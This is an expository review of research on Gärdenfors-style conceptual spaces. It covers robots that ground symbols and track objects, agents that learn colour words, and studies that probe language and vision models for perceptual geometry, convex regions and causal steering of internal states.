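Chella's group used the architecture in CiceRobot, which gave guided tours of the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento in Sicily. In one scene, the robot produced logical statements that its path was free, an armchair was in front of it, another was to its right, and a column was to its left. A statement such as "Front_of(robot, a1)" is easy to turn into an English sentence.

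The robot produced these statements by first estimating its position. It generated a set of possible positions and, for each one, used the knoxels to draw the image its camera should receive from there. It compared the long vertical edges in each drawing with those in the real image, kept the positions that matched best and repeated the process. It then took the description from the knoxels used in the best-matching drawing.

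The robot located itself in a three-dimensional model that already contained the armchairs. This is a good way to link camera images to words in a familiar room, but it tests how well the robot can locate itself more than how well it can recognise an armchair it has never seen. Chella and Gaglio acknowledge that, with the technology of the time, the system could keep up only with simple scenes in which a few objects moved slowly.

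The model also helps the robot plan. In *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment*, Chella and Macaluso (2007) have the robot simulate each available action and choose, for instance, the one whose result is closest to the goal. Older planners such as STRIPS describe an action by the logical statements it adds and deletes. In the simulated room, whatever the robot doesn't touch stays where it is, which is a practical answer to part of the frame problem. But choosing the result closest to the goal can mislead the robot. For example, if the goal is in the next room, the closest spot the robot can reach may be against the wall between the two rooms.

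Chella and Macaluso also came closest to testing a robot without its conceptual layer. They ran CiceRobot with the full system and then with a simple controller that estimated its position only from odometry, the record of its wheel movements. The two routes began close together, drifted apart, converged as the robot turned back along the corridor, and then separated again. Chella and Macaluso conclude that the full system was more precise.

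The plot shows the gap between the two routes over time, but not how far either was from the intended route. It would be no surprise if the full system did better, because odometry errors add up and a camera can correct them. The simple controller lacked both the camera matching and the three-dimensional model. A fairer comparison would be with a system that recognises places from the camera by some other method and differs from CiceRobot only in having no conceptual space.

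### Keeping hold of an object

A robot that has named an object must keep the name attached to that object as the sensor data change. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, called this the anchoring problem and identified three basic tasks: finding an object that fits a description, tracking it, and reacquiring it after losing sight of it. Anchoring is narrower than symbol grounding because it concerns individual objects, such as "cup-22", and does not address how words like "blue" get their meaning.

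Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe a robot that patrolled corridors and inspected garbage cans. When its camera detected a new can, the robot created an anchor, a record with a name, a symbolic description and a list of measured properties such as colour, size and position. It then drove up to the can and measured its smell with an electronic nose. If the can later looked different from another angle, the robot updated the visual properties and kept the smell reading.

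Two of the cans were green and looked alike. The robot had smelled ethanol at one of them, but the smell of the other was unknown. If someone asks for a green can that smells of ethanol, the first can is a complete match. The second is a partial match, because everything the robot has observed about it fits the request.

In a version by Chella and others, a single point in a conceptual space represents all the features of an object, so the anchoring tasks become geometric. A description such as "small green can" picks out a region, and the robot finds the can by looking for a point in that region. If the can's smell is unknown, the can is represented by a set of possible points, one for each smell it might have. It is a partial match if only some of these points lie in the region.

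To track an object, the robot extends the path of the object's point, as with the rolling apple earlier, and picks the new observation nearest to the predicted position. Suppose a can has moved from 1.0 to 1.2 metres along a corridor, so the robot expects it at 1.4. If the robot now sees one green can at 1.5 and another at 2.3, it should attach the old name to the can at 1.5. It can use the same method to find a can that went out of sight, though the prediction becomes less reliable the longer the can is hidden.

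A robot also has to decide when to stop tracking an object. The corridor robot gave each anchor a "life" value, which fell whenever the can did not appear at its expected position. When the value reached zero, the robot deleted the anchor. Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution to a difficult problem, since a missing can may be gone for good or just hidden.

Anchoring can also involve several machines. In a system by LeBlanc and Saffiotti, which Coradeschi and Loutfi describe, a mobile robot and a ceiling camera both observed a parcel while a reader picked up its radio tag. Each device represented its information in its own space, inspired by Gärdenfors, and then in a shared one. If the robot puts the parcel between 2 and 4 metres from the door and the camera puts it between 3 and 5, the two ranges overlap between 3 and 4, so the parcel is placed there. Taking the overlap works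 better here than for combining concepts such as "pet" and "fish", because both devices are describing the same parcel.

### Separate spaces for separate qualities

In *Learning through Observation and Imitation*, Chella, Dindo and Gaglio gave a robot with an arm and a hand two conceptual spaces, one for the colours and shapes of objects and one for their positions and spatial relations. The robot watched a person rearrange objects on a table and noted which ones the person moved, which lay close to those and which seemed irrelevant. If it met an unfamiliar object, it asked what the object was.

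When given a new arrangement, the robot compared it with every scene it remembered, gave points for matching colours, shapes and relative positions, and repeated the task from the highest-scoring scene. Infantino (2007) emphasises in *Imitation Learning and Anchoring through Conceptual Spaces* that the same representation is used in both directions, upwards to learn an action and downwards to connect symbols with what the robot perceives. Chella and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy example of two demonstrated tasks but report no success rate.

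In *Grounding Concepts as Emerging Clusters in Multiple Conceptual Spaces*, Pirrone and Chella (2019) propose separating the qualities further. Their robot would divide a camera image into patches that are uniform in colour, texture, shape and position. Each patch would become a point in several small spaces, such as a three-dimensional one for colour and a two-dimensional one for surface curvature. Each cluster of points would form a concept, with its centre as the prototype and its convex hull as the border. An example far from every known cluster would start a new one, so the robot wouldn't have to redraw a whole Voronoi tessellation.

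An object space then brings the qualities back together. Pirrone and Chella object to listing all the coordinates side by side, partly because distances become less informative in a space with many dimensions, and partly because qualities affect each other. For example, a curved surface looks darker where it turns away from the light. They represent an object with colour $c$, shape $s$ and texture $t$ by a product,

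$$O=c\otimes s\otimes t$$

which multiplies every coordinate of each quality by every coordinate of the others. A learning program would then attach names to the products.

The product has more dimensions than the list it replaces. If colour has three coordinates, shape two and texture four, the list has 9 numbers and the product has 24. The product can also lose information. A colour of (2, 4) with a curvature of (1, 3) gives (2, 6, 4, 12), and so does a colour of (1, 2) with a curvature of (2, 6). A flat surface has a curvature of (0, 0), so every flat object would get a row of zeros whatever its colour. Adding a constant 1 to each quality's coordinates would prevent this loss, because the product would then also contain the original numbers, but it would add more dimensions.

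Pirrone and Chella were developing the system on a Pepper humanoid robot and reported no results. All four qualities come from the camera, so the proposal combines several domains but uses only one sense.

### Agents that learn their own categories

People supplied many of these robots' categories. In 2005, Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme studied whether simulated agents could develop colour categories of their own and come to share them. Each agent received colours as points in CIELAB, the space used in the colour-naming studies, and built its categories from radial basis units.

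The agents learned by playing two games. In the first, an agent saw several colours and had to find a category that fitted one of them and none of the others. If it had no such category, it adjusted an old one or created a new one. In the second, one agent named the category and another had to guess which colour it meant. Successful words and their links to categories became stronger. Agents that played only the first game each developed workable categories of their own, while those that also played the second developed categories that were more alike. This fits Gärdenfors' idea of a meeting of minds, and adds a learning process that Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide.

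In *From Continuous Observations to Symbolic Concepts*, Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls (2020) used a similar game with a tutor who already knew the words. The scenes came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres. The tutor chose an object and, from a vocabulary of 19 words such as "red", "large" and "left", said one that set it apart from the rest. The learner pointed to the object it thought the tutor meant, and the tutor then showed it the right one.

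The learner saw each object as a list of numbers. In one version, simple rules produced ten of them from the known properties of the object, with some random noise. In the other, a neural network outlined the objects in the picture and a program measured 20 features, including average hue, number of corners and share of bright pixels. For each word, the learner stored the average and the spread of every feature, along with a certainty between 0 and 1 that the feature mattered. How well an object $O$ fits a concept $C$ with $n$ features is

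$$S(C,O)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_a c_a\,\max\!\left(1-\frac{|z_a|}{2},\,-1\right)$$

where $c_a$ is the certainty for feature $a$, and $z_a$ is the number of standard deviations between the object's value and the average. Suppose "large" has an average area of 80 and a standard deviation of 5. An object with an area of 85 then scores 0.5 on that feature, and one with an area of 95 scores −0.5.

The certainties begin at 0.5. After each game, the learner raises them for the features that best separate the chosen object from the others in the scene and lowers the rest. If the tutor says "red" and points to a red cube beside a blue cube of the same size, the certainty for hue rises and the one for size falls. The certainties work like the salience weights in Gärdenfors' theory, but the learner adjusts them by a definite rule, while the theory leaves the modeller to set them.

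Apart from the cut-off at −1, the formula measures city-block distance across all the features, including the three numbers for colour, for which Gärdenfors would use Euclidean distance. The features also describe absolute positions, but "left" is relative, so an object in the middle of the picture may be the leftmost in one scene and the rightmost in another.

Nevens and colleagues report that the learner needs few examples, can combine its concepts, and can apply them to objects it hasn't seen. They also mention a neural network by Mao and colleagues that learned visual concepts with 99.9 per cent accuracy from 5,000 images while answering questions about pictures. A system with readable features can hardly beat that accuracy, but the learner adapts after each game, and a person can look up why it called something large.

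In both experiments, the researchers decided what the agents could measure. Hadi Banaee, Erik Schaffernicht and Amy Loutfi automated part of that choice in 2018. Their method starts with labelled numerical data and a pool of measurable features. It selects the features that best distinguish the labels, groups them into domains and builds a region for each concept. It can then describe a new item in words. They tested the method on images of leaves and on signals recorded over time, checking how well the descriptions identified new items. They also compared it with other ways of generating descriptions, which is one of the few comparisons with a system built differently. People still had to supply the pool of features, and each feature needed a name that would make sense in a description.

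### Human actions and chess strategies

In 2017, Zahra Gharaee, Gärdenfors and Magnus Johnsson built a system that recognises actions from the positions of a person's joints, measured by a depth camera. A self-organising map like Kohonen's assigns each posture to a point on a grid, so an action becomes a path across the grid. A second map groups similar paths, and a final network learns the names of the actions.

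They compared versions of the system that received only joint positions with versions that also received the joints' speeds and accelerations. The added information improved recognition. This fits Gärdenfors' view that people represent actions by forces, but a recogniser could also benefit from acceleration without representing forces. *Human Action Recognition and Assessment via Deep Neural Network Self-Organization* (2020) describes a related family of networks that combine posture and motion and are inspired by maps in the brain's cortex. It shows that the general method doesn't depend on the theory of conceptual spaces.

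Chess is a harder test because no sensor measures a strategy. In *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, Hadi Banaee and Stephanie Lowry describe each position with seven numbers, such as the balance of material, the number of legal moves and the control of the four central squares. They group these into three domains, territory, force and conflict. A game forms two paths through the space, one for each player, because each player's position has its own values.

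Banaee and Lowry drew regions by hand for three chess strategies: attacking the king, sacrificing material for a better position, and dominating space. The system recognises a strategy when a player's path stays in that strategy's region for several consecutive moves and heads towards its centre. In a 1962 game between Tal and Hecht, White's path approached the king-attack region after move 15 and stayed inside it for three moves, and expert commentary described an assault. In a 1961 game between Petrosian and Pachman, White's path stayed in the sacrifice region for two moves after giving up material, which also matched the commentary.

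Two games are enough to show that the method runs, but not how often it reports an attack where there is none. The definition of a king attack is also unsettled, since one passage gives the strategy low vulnerability and another gives it high. The domains are based on chess knowledge, not on tests of which dimensions people can separate. By Gärdenfors' verbal definition, all seven would seem to belong together, because every position has a value on each. Banaee and Lowry accept that their choices limit the system and name automatic discovery of dimensions as an open problem.

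### What the systems were compared with

The table lists the input of the main systems, the source of their dimensions and the closest thing to a comparison.

| System | Input | Source of the dimensions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiceRobot (Chella and Macaluso) | Camera, wheel movements | Researchers | Wheel movements alone |
| Corridor robot (Coradeschi and Loutfi) | Camera, electronic nose | Researchers | None |
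| Steels and Belpaeme's agents | Colour values | CIELAB | Agents that didn't talk |
| CLEVR learner (Nevens and colleagues) | Features of pictured objects | Researchers, with learned weights | Simulated and measured features |
| Banaee, Schaffernicht and Loutfi's method | Leaf images, signals over time | Program, from a supplied pool | Other ways of generating descriptions |
| Gharaee, Gärdenfors and Johnsson's system | Joint positions | Researchers | No speeds or accelerations |
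| Chess program (*Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*) | Board positions | Researchers | Commentary on two games |

None of these comparisons removes only the conceptual space. The systems also combine fewer senses than the apple example requires. Chella writes in *Conceptual Spaces and Robotic Emotions* that a related museum robot's space contains only visual features, and leaves sound for later. The corridor robot combines sight and smell, but a separate component classifies and names each smell. Storing that name next to a can's colour doesn't require any shared geometry.

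*Knowledge-Driven Semantic Communication Enabled by the Geometry of Meaning* (Wheeler and Natarajan, 2023) describes a communication system that transmits what a picture means without transmitting the picture. A trained neural network turns the image into a point in a conceptual space designed by hand, and the system sends only the coordinates. In simulations based on a virtual-reality therapy, it sent over 99.9 per cent less data than a conventional system. The two conveyed the meaning about equally well when the signal was very weak or very strong. Over a range of medium to strong signals, the probability of a misunderstanding was about 0.25 lower than with another method that transmits meanings.

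Much of the saving comes from sending a few numbers instead of an image, and a single word would be shorter still. The geometry can help when there is noise. If interference shifts a hue slightly, the point will probably stay in the region for "red", while an error in a numbered list of colours could turn "red" into "blue". This advantage depends on a small set of meanings that somebody has already arranged in a space.

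### Robots without a designed space

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which learn from images, language and movements together. An early example is Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023. Its developers took a network that had learned from pictures and text on the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", the network outputs a movement in the form of text. It divides each part of the movement, such as a shift to the left or a turn of the gripper, into 256 steps and outputs a step number for each part.

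Such a robot learns its representations in training, so nobody has to give it a colour domain or draw a region for apples. This avoids the need to choose dimensions by hand, which held back most of the systems above. However, its builders can't read off why it mistook a tomato for an apple, or correct one concept by moving a border. They have to retrain the network or change its instructions. A direct test would train two versions of the same robot on the same data, one of which had to pass everything through a layer of a few named dimensions. If that version learned new objects from fewer examples, or made errors that were easier to fix, engineers would have a reason to add the layer.

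Some research lies between the two approaches. *Kick-starting concept formation with intrinsically motivated learning* describes a simulated agent that represents its own motor commands and what it senses in one internal space. At first the points mean nothing. The agent receives a reward when the point for a command and the point for its sensed result move closer together, so it gradually discovers which actions have reliable effects. The agent's designers supply a way of measuring distance, but the agent learns what the points stand for.

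*Lexical Consensus* (2026) takes its space from a trained network, so no engineer had to list the quality dimensions. Its agents learn words for regions in the output of DINOv2-small, a vision network that stays fixed. How well a word becomes established depends on how the taught category relates to the way the network already arranges images. The agents don't learn to perceive, and *Lexical Consensus* doesn't claim to solve the whole symbol grounding problem.

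## Conceptual spaces found in language models and vision networks

The agents in *Lexical Consensus* learned words on top of a vision network not designed around conceptual spaces. Large language models have no conceptual layer either. Their basic training only teaches them to predict the next piece of text, yet they can answer many questions about sweet foods and similar colours. If such networks develop something like Gärdenfors' spaces on their own, an engineer could extract a space from a network instead of designing one.

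### Why an embedding is not yet a conceptual space

A language model represents each word by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* explains that training gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. Distances between embeddings therefore carry information about similarity, as distances in a conceptual space do.

But the axes usually have no meaning of their own, and distances can't identify them, just as they can't in the maps made from similarity ratings. Suppose a fruit has sweetness 8 and sourness 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes its coordinates to about 7.1 and −4.2, neither of which measures sweetness. An embedding may likewise contain sweetness as a direction that mixes all the axes, and someone then has to find that direction.

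Embeddings also mix the domains. A lemon resembles a banana in colour and a lime in taste, and all three words turn up in recipes and shopping lists. The distance between two embeddings combines all of this, so we can't use it to measure how similar the tastes are. Text itself is a distorted record of what things are like. Paik and colleagues noted in 2021 that "green banana" is more common in writing than "yellow banana", presumably because writers seldom mention a colour that readers expect.

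### Recovering the dimensions of taste

One way to find a direction for sweetness is to average the embeddings of some sweet foods and subtract the average for some foods that aren't sweet. The result depends heavily on the examples. If banana is the only sweet food in the list, the direction may represent yellowness instead.

Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, replace the examples with a description of a prototype. They embed the phrase "a very sweet food", embed the name of each food, and multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

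$$\text{sweetness}(e)=\text{emb}(e)\cdot\text{emb}(\text{“a very sweet food”})$$

This sum is called the dot product. For lists scaled to length 1, it is larger the closer their directions are. If the prototype is at (0.6, 0.8), cake at (0.8, 0.6) and cucumber at (1, 0), cake scores 0.96 and cucumber 0.6. Ranking the foods by this score orders them by sweetness without needing examples of sweet foods.

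With an ordinary language model the method hardly works, because general descriptions such as "a very sweet food" lie in a different part of the space from the names of foods. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model further on a small set of 123 properties, which they had GPT-4o generate. Each property, such as "long river", came with seven examples, such as the Nile and the Amazon, and four properties that the examples lack. Three of these were related, such as "short river", and one was absurd, such as "small city". If $c$ is the average embedding of the seven examples, $p_0$ the embedding of the right property and $p_1,\ldots,p_4$ those of the wrong ones, training reduces

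$$-\log\frac{\exp(p_0\cdot c/T)}{\sum_{k=0}^{4}\exp(p_k\cdot c/T)}$$

with $T=0.25$. Suppose the right property has a dot product of 0.5 with the examples and each wrong one has 0.25. The fraction is then 0.40. If training raises the first dot product to 0.75, the fraction rises to 0.65. In this way the descriptions move towards the things they describe. A second part of the training used human ratings of rocks, smells and music to teach the model to put things in order, but it included no ratings of taste.

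The test used people's ratings of 590 foods on six dimensions, with 340 pairs of foods for each dimension. The score is the percentage of pairs the method ordered correctly, so guessing would give about 50. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B, a fairly small open model from 2024, and how closely its final scores correlated with the human ratings.

| Dimension | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Correlation with ratings |
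|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 55.6 | 78.2 | 0.75 |
| Saltiness | 57.6 | 79.1 | 0.62 |
| Sourness | 50.6 | 70.0 | 0.56 |
| Bitterness | 47.1 | 60.6 | 0.28 |
| Umami | 62.1 | 72.9 | 0.52 |
| Fattiness | 48.2 | 75.0 | 0.56 |
| Average | 53.5 | 72.6 | |

Almost all the improvement came from the 123 properties, which alone gave an average of 72.4. The method also did better than the same model fine-tuned to compare two foods directly, which averaged 68.6. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that simply answered the questions, did slightly worse on average.

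The errors suggest that the scores depend too much on single words. The method overestimated the sweetness of coffee with sugar, the saltiness of radish with salt and the fattiness of broccoli with cream.

The results outside taste varied more. For 30 types of rock, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for lightness and 0.55 for density, but only 0.23 for grain size and 0.01 for roughness. For 200 smells, it was 0.49 for pleasantness, which is also the most consistent dimension in studies of human smell, and below 0.3 for intensity, irritability and familiarity. For music, which people had rated by the emotions they felt while listening, the correlations ranged from 0.23 for wonder to 0.51 for tenderness. The network's only input was the titles, and it overestimated how transcendent a track by a group called Soul Position was, probably because of the word "soul".

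It is unclear how much of this space existed before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data didn't specify which foods are sweet, so the model must have learned that from its original training text. But when Kumar and colleagues left the model unchanged and rotated the embeddings of the descriptions to line up with those of the things described, the average was only 54.6. The information was already in the network, but fine-tuning helped arrange it so that a dot product could extract it.

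The result is also not yet a full conceptual space. Each food gets six coordinates, and Kumar and colleagues expect the distances between them to match the similarities people perceive, but they did not test this or draw any regions. When they used the method to choose recipes from written requests, it was right 67.6 per cent of the time and had trouble with requests such as "lactose-free" and "without cranberry sauce". Regions have the same trouble with negation. The original Llama3-8B was right 89.4 per cent of the time when it answered the questions directly, so it could use information that the dot products did not capture.

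### Colour in models trained on text

Researchers had found traces of sensory structure in language models several years earlier. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the representations of colour words in text-only models with CIELAB, the colour space used in the naming studies, and found a significant correspondence. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few colour names with their numerical codes and asked for the names of other colours. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, often answered with a name from the right part of the colour space. Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023), in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, found that fine-tuned small models could match or beat the largest GPT-3 at ranking things on perceptual dimensions.

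In a broader comparison published in 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli described in text, covering pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. The ratings correlated with human ones in all six cases, and multidimensional scaling recovered the colour circle and a spiral for pitch, on which notes an octave apart lie close together. The models produced these ratings as text, so the ratings don't show how the models represent colour or pitch internally.

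Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, looked inside six open models, five of them trained only on text. They fed in descriptions of colours in several languages and recorded the network's state at every layer. For each layer, they made a table of how similar every two descriptions were in the network and another of how similar the colours were in CIELAB. After subtracting the averages and scaling each table to the same overall size, they computed

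$$A=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

where $K$ is the network's table and $L$ is the one from CIELAB. A value of 1 means that the two have the same pattern, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

The match was weak, between 0 and 0.2. It was usually highest in the early to middle layers and fell towards the output. The tables for different languages matched each other better, with values from 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared between languages, but not the geometry of colour perception.

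Yet simple classifiers identified colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy from the layers with the highest match. Both results can be true because the vectors mix colour with other domains. Suppose a network used 3 coordinates for colour and 300 for everything else about a phrase, and all 303 varied equally. Colour would then account for about 1 per cent of the squared distance between two phrases. Even if the 3 colour coordinates reproduced CIELAB perfectly, the overall match would be poor, but a classifier could still find them. A low match for the whole vector is therefore weak evidence that it contains no colour space.

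The descriptions also limited how close the match could be. One collection contains names that people invented for particular shades, such as "garden's darkest night" and the French for "girlfriend", from which no one could work out a colour. The match was closer and more persistent for a standard set of colour chips. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

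Vision networks can be tested on the colours themselves. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compares such networks with a model in which human colour categories overlap at the edges. Overlapping categories are closer than sharp ones to how people name borderline colours.

### Dimensions of objects

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements of whole objects, the same 1,854 that Hebart and colleagues had used. The judgements came from people, ChatGPT-3.5, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which can also process images.

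Their method gives each object $i$ a list $x_i$ of numbers that are never negative and mostly close to zero. The probability that $i$ and $j$ go together, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$P=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose the two dimensions are "food-related" and "round", with an apple at (2, 1), bread at (1, 0) and a ball at (0, 1). The ball then has a probability of about 0.67 of being the odd one out, and the bread about 0.24. A program adjusts the lists until they predict the judgements as well as possible. Rotating the axes would generally make some numbers negative or replace zeros with other values, so the method favours particular axes. A person can then name each axis by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

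This produced 66 dimensions for the people and 66 for each of the two models. Most of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret. The models' spaces resembled both the human space and activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

These dimensions differ from Gärdenfors's, though. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 human dimensions of this kind and uses them to make multimodal models more human-like. White, red, black and orange are separate dimensions, where Gärdenfors would use hue, saturation and brightness. "Animal-related" is a category, which he would treat as a region. "Wood-related or brown" combines a material with a colour. The numbers work more like Tversky's features, each present to some degree, than like coordinates within separate domains. The dimensions derived from people share this pattern, so it may come from the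 method or the task, and it tells us little about how the models differ from us.

Similar judgements don't guarantee similar representations either. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared spaces derived from lists of features, odd-one-out judgements and direct ratings. For people, the three tasks gave much the same structure, as we would expect if people used one space for all of them. For the language models of the time, the structure differed between tasks, although a space built from GPT-3's odd-one-out judgements accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in the corresponding human distances. An experiment with only one task would not have revealed this inconsistency. Repeating the comparison with current models would show whether their spaces have become more consistent across tasks.

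### What text leaves out

If language models learn about the senses from text, they should do worst on the features people write about least. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 concepts. The models came close to human ratings for features that don't depend on the senses or the body, such as how pleasant something is, but did worse on those involving the senses or movement. Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern, with the poorest match for movement, and reported that models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see such comparisons as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through experience.

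*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a similar gap with a different method. It derived representations of objects from LLaMA3-70B and used them to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The accuracy of the predictions fell short of 67.67 per cent, the limit set by how often people agree with each other. The representations also differed from human ones on visual dimensions.

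Many of these studies use ratings of how strongly a word is associated with each sense or part of the body. The best-known set covers nearly 40,000 English words, six senses, including the sense of one's own body, and five body parts. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) tries to predict these ratings from embeddings. A high taste rating for "lemon" shows that the word is strongly associated with taste, but not that lemons are sour. How well a model predicts the ratings therefore doesn't show whether it has a good taste space.

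The gap doesn't seem permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning a model on some of the human ratings can substantially improve its ratings of other words. As with the taste dimensions, it is unclear how much the extra training adds new information and how much it makes existing information easier to read.

### Convexity inside trained networks

Gärdenfors predicts convex regions as well as suitable dimensions. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) looked for such regions in networks that process photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, wrist movements and images of blood cells. All the networks had learned from unlabelled data before they learned the categories.

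They measured convexity in two ways. For the straight-line measure, they took two items that the network put in the same category and calculated ten evenly spaced points between them at a given layer. They then fed each point through the rest of the network. If eight of the ten ended up in that category, the pair scored 0.8. For the second measure, they linked each item to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through these links between two items of the same category, and counted how many items on the route belonged to that category. A crescent-shaped region can score well on the second measure but not on the first, because the route can follow the curve.

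Both scores were well above what random labels would give for all five kinds of data, and they generally rose when the researchers fine-tuned the networks on the categories. Approximate convexity is therefore common, but it is less clear that this supports Gärdenfors, because part of the convexity follows from how these networks are built. The last step gives each category $k$ a score $w_k\cdot x+b_k$ and picks the highest, so the borders between categories are flat, as in a Voronoi tessellation, and the regions in the last layer are always convex. A network trained to separate the digits 1, 4 and 7 from all the others would also have convex regions there, though "1, 4 or 7" is not a natural concept. Testing the prediction would require comparing natural categories with arbitrary ones of the same size in the earlier layers, before any fine-tuning.

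Tětková and colleagues also asked whether convexity helps learning. After fine-tuning, the network tended to recognise a category better if it had been more convex beforehand. Jensen (2025), reporting on the published version of the study in *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us*, writes that "the more convex the regions are, the better" the model learns. The relation seems to be real but small, since the correlations in the 2023 version were only 0.22 and 0.24, which means that convexity accounted for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The calculation also combined all five kinds of data, whose convexity scores aren't directly comparable.

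Convexity isn't a reliable sign that a network represents things as people do. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compared the convexity of image networks with how well they predicted people's odd-one-out choices. The correlation between the two was 0.91 in the first half of the layers. In the second half, it was 0.4 for networks without fine-tuning and −0.54 for those with it. Fine-tuning for a particular set of labels can apparently make regions more convex while moving the representation away from human similarity judgments.

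### Where the geometry comes from

The geometry in these networks may be a good solution that any capable learner would tend to find, or it may only reflect how human conceptual spaces shape what people write. In the second case, a language model's colour circle is weak evidence of what other learners would find.

The order of the days of the week has to come from people, since nothing in nature puts Tuesday after Monday. Recent work by Karkada and colleagues and by Prieto and colleagues traces the circle of weekdays inside language models to statistical patterns in their training text. The structure of colour could come from people or from nature. To test whether a model's colour circle comes from the text, one could train a model on text with colour words systematically swapped and see whether the circle changed to match.

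To test the other explanation, one could train a vision network without captions or labels and see whether it arranged colours in a circle. However, a network trained on ordinary photographs would still receive colours reduced to three numbers, because cameras record red, green and blue to match the three kinds of cone cell in human eyes. Training a network on full spectra of light would be a cleaner test. The networks for wrist movements and blood cells come somewhat closer to learning without human concepts, since their first training used no words, but people chose the categories whose convexity Tětková and colleagues measured.

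### Readable structure and used structure

A classifier can find a pattern in a network even if the pattern has no effect on what the network does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares this with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. You need a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, to test whether a pattern in a network has an effect, you need to change the network's internal state and observe the output.

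In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the geometry of Llama 3.1 8B's internal states with that of its outputs, citing Gärdenfors as one of their inspirations. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At one layer, they averaged the internal states for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop in the order of the week. They did the same with the probabilities the model gave to each day. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months, 0.999 for letters and 0.999 for people's ages. Straight-line distances between the internal states gave lower correlations, from 0.36 to 0.89.

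They then replaced the network's state with a series of points leading from one day to another. The most probable answer moved through the days in order when the points followed the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they followed a straight line. In some tasks, the straight line also gave more probability to unrelated words than to any one answer of the right kind. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for internal states that would produce the natural sequence of outputs, and the states they found followed the curve.

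This is much better evidence than a classifier provides, because the geometry predicts what happens when someone changes the state. The geometry also affects what "between" should mean. If the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. The arc from Monday to Thursday is convex if we measure along the circle, but not if we use straight lines. Gärdenfors deals with the same problem by using polar coordinates for colour words and for "far".

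The researchers changed the model's state at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where the network has probably computed most of its answer. The curve may represent the answer "Friday" without helping to compute it. Changing the state at an earlier layer and checking whether the model then counts on correctly from the new day would test this. Taste or colour domains might also behave differently, because weekdays and letters are conventional sequences.

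*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) intervened on colour in networks that process images and text. The researchers derived a vector for each of six colours from synthetic pictures. Then, for photographs of real objects, they removed the vector for the object's colour from the network's state and inserted another, so that the network would, for example, describe a red object as blue. The vectors worked on photographs with complicated lighting, which suggests that the network uses them. But swapping would work equally well if the six colours had random codes, with similar colours no closer together than dissimilar ones. To test for a colour space, one would have to move the state gradually from red to yellow and see whether the network reports orange on the way.

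A model may also answer questions about a concept poorly even when a classifier can read that concept from its internal states. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested small open models with questions about whether one English place is east of, far from or next to another. In most of the models, classifiers could read the spatial concepts from the internal states, even for new words and a new region. Yet the models often gave incompatible answers, for instance about whether a place was east or west of another. Giving them the measured distance, and even the distance that counts as "far", did not improve their answers. These results don't show that the models failed to use a spatial map they had, because recognising that a question is about direction is easier than knowing the direction.

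*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) breaks the effect of an internal structure into three factors: roughly, how much a change at that point can affect the output, how strongly the output for the concept responds, and whether the change is in the right direction. A structure that is easy to read can score low on any of them. One failed intervention therefore doesn't show that a concept is unused, since the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or direction.

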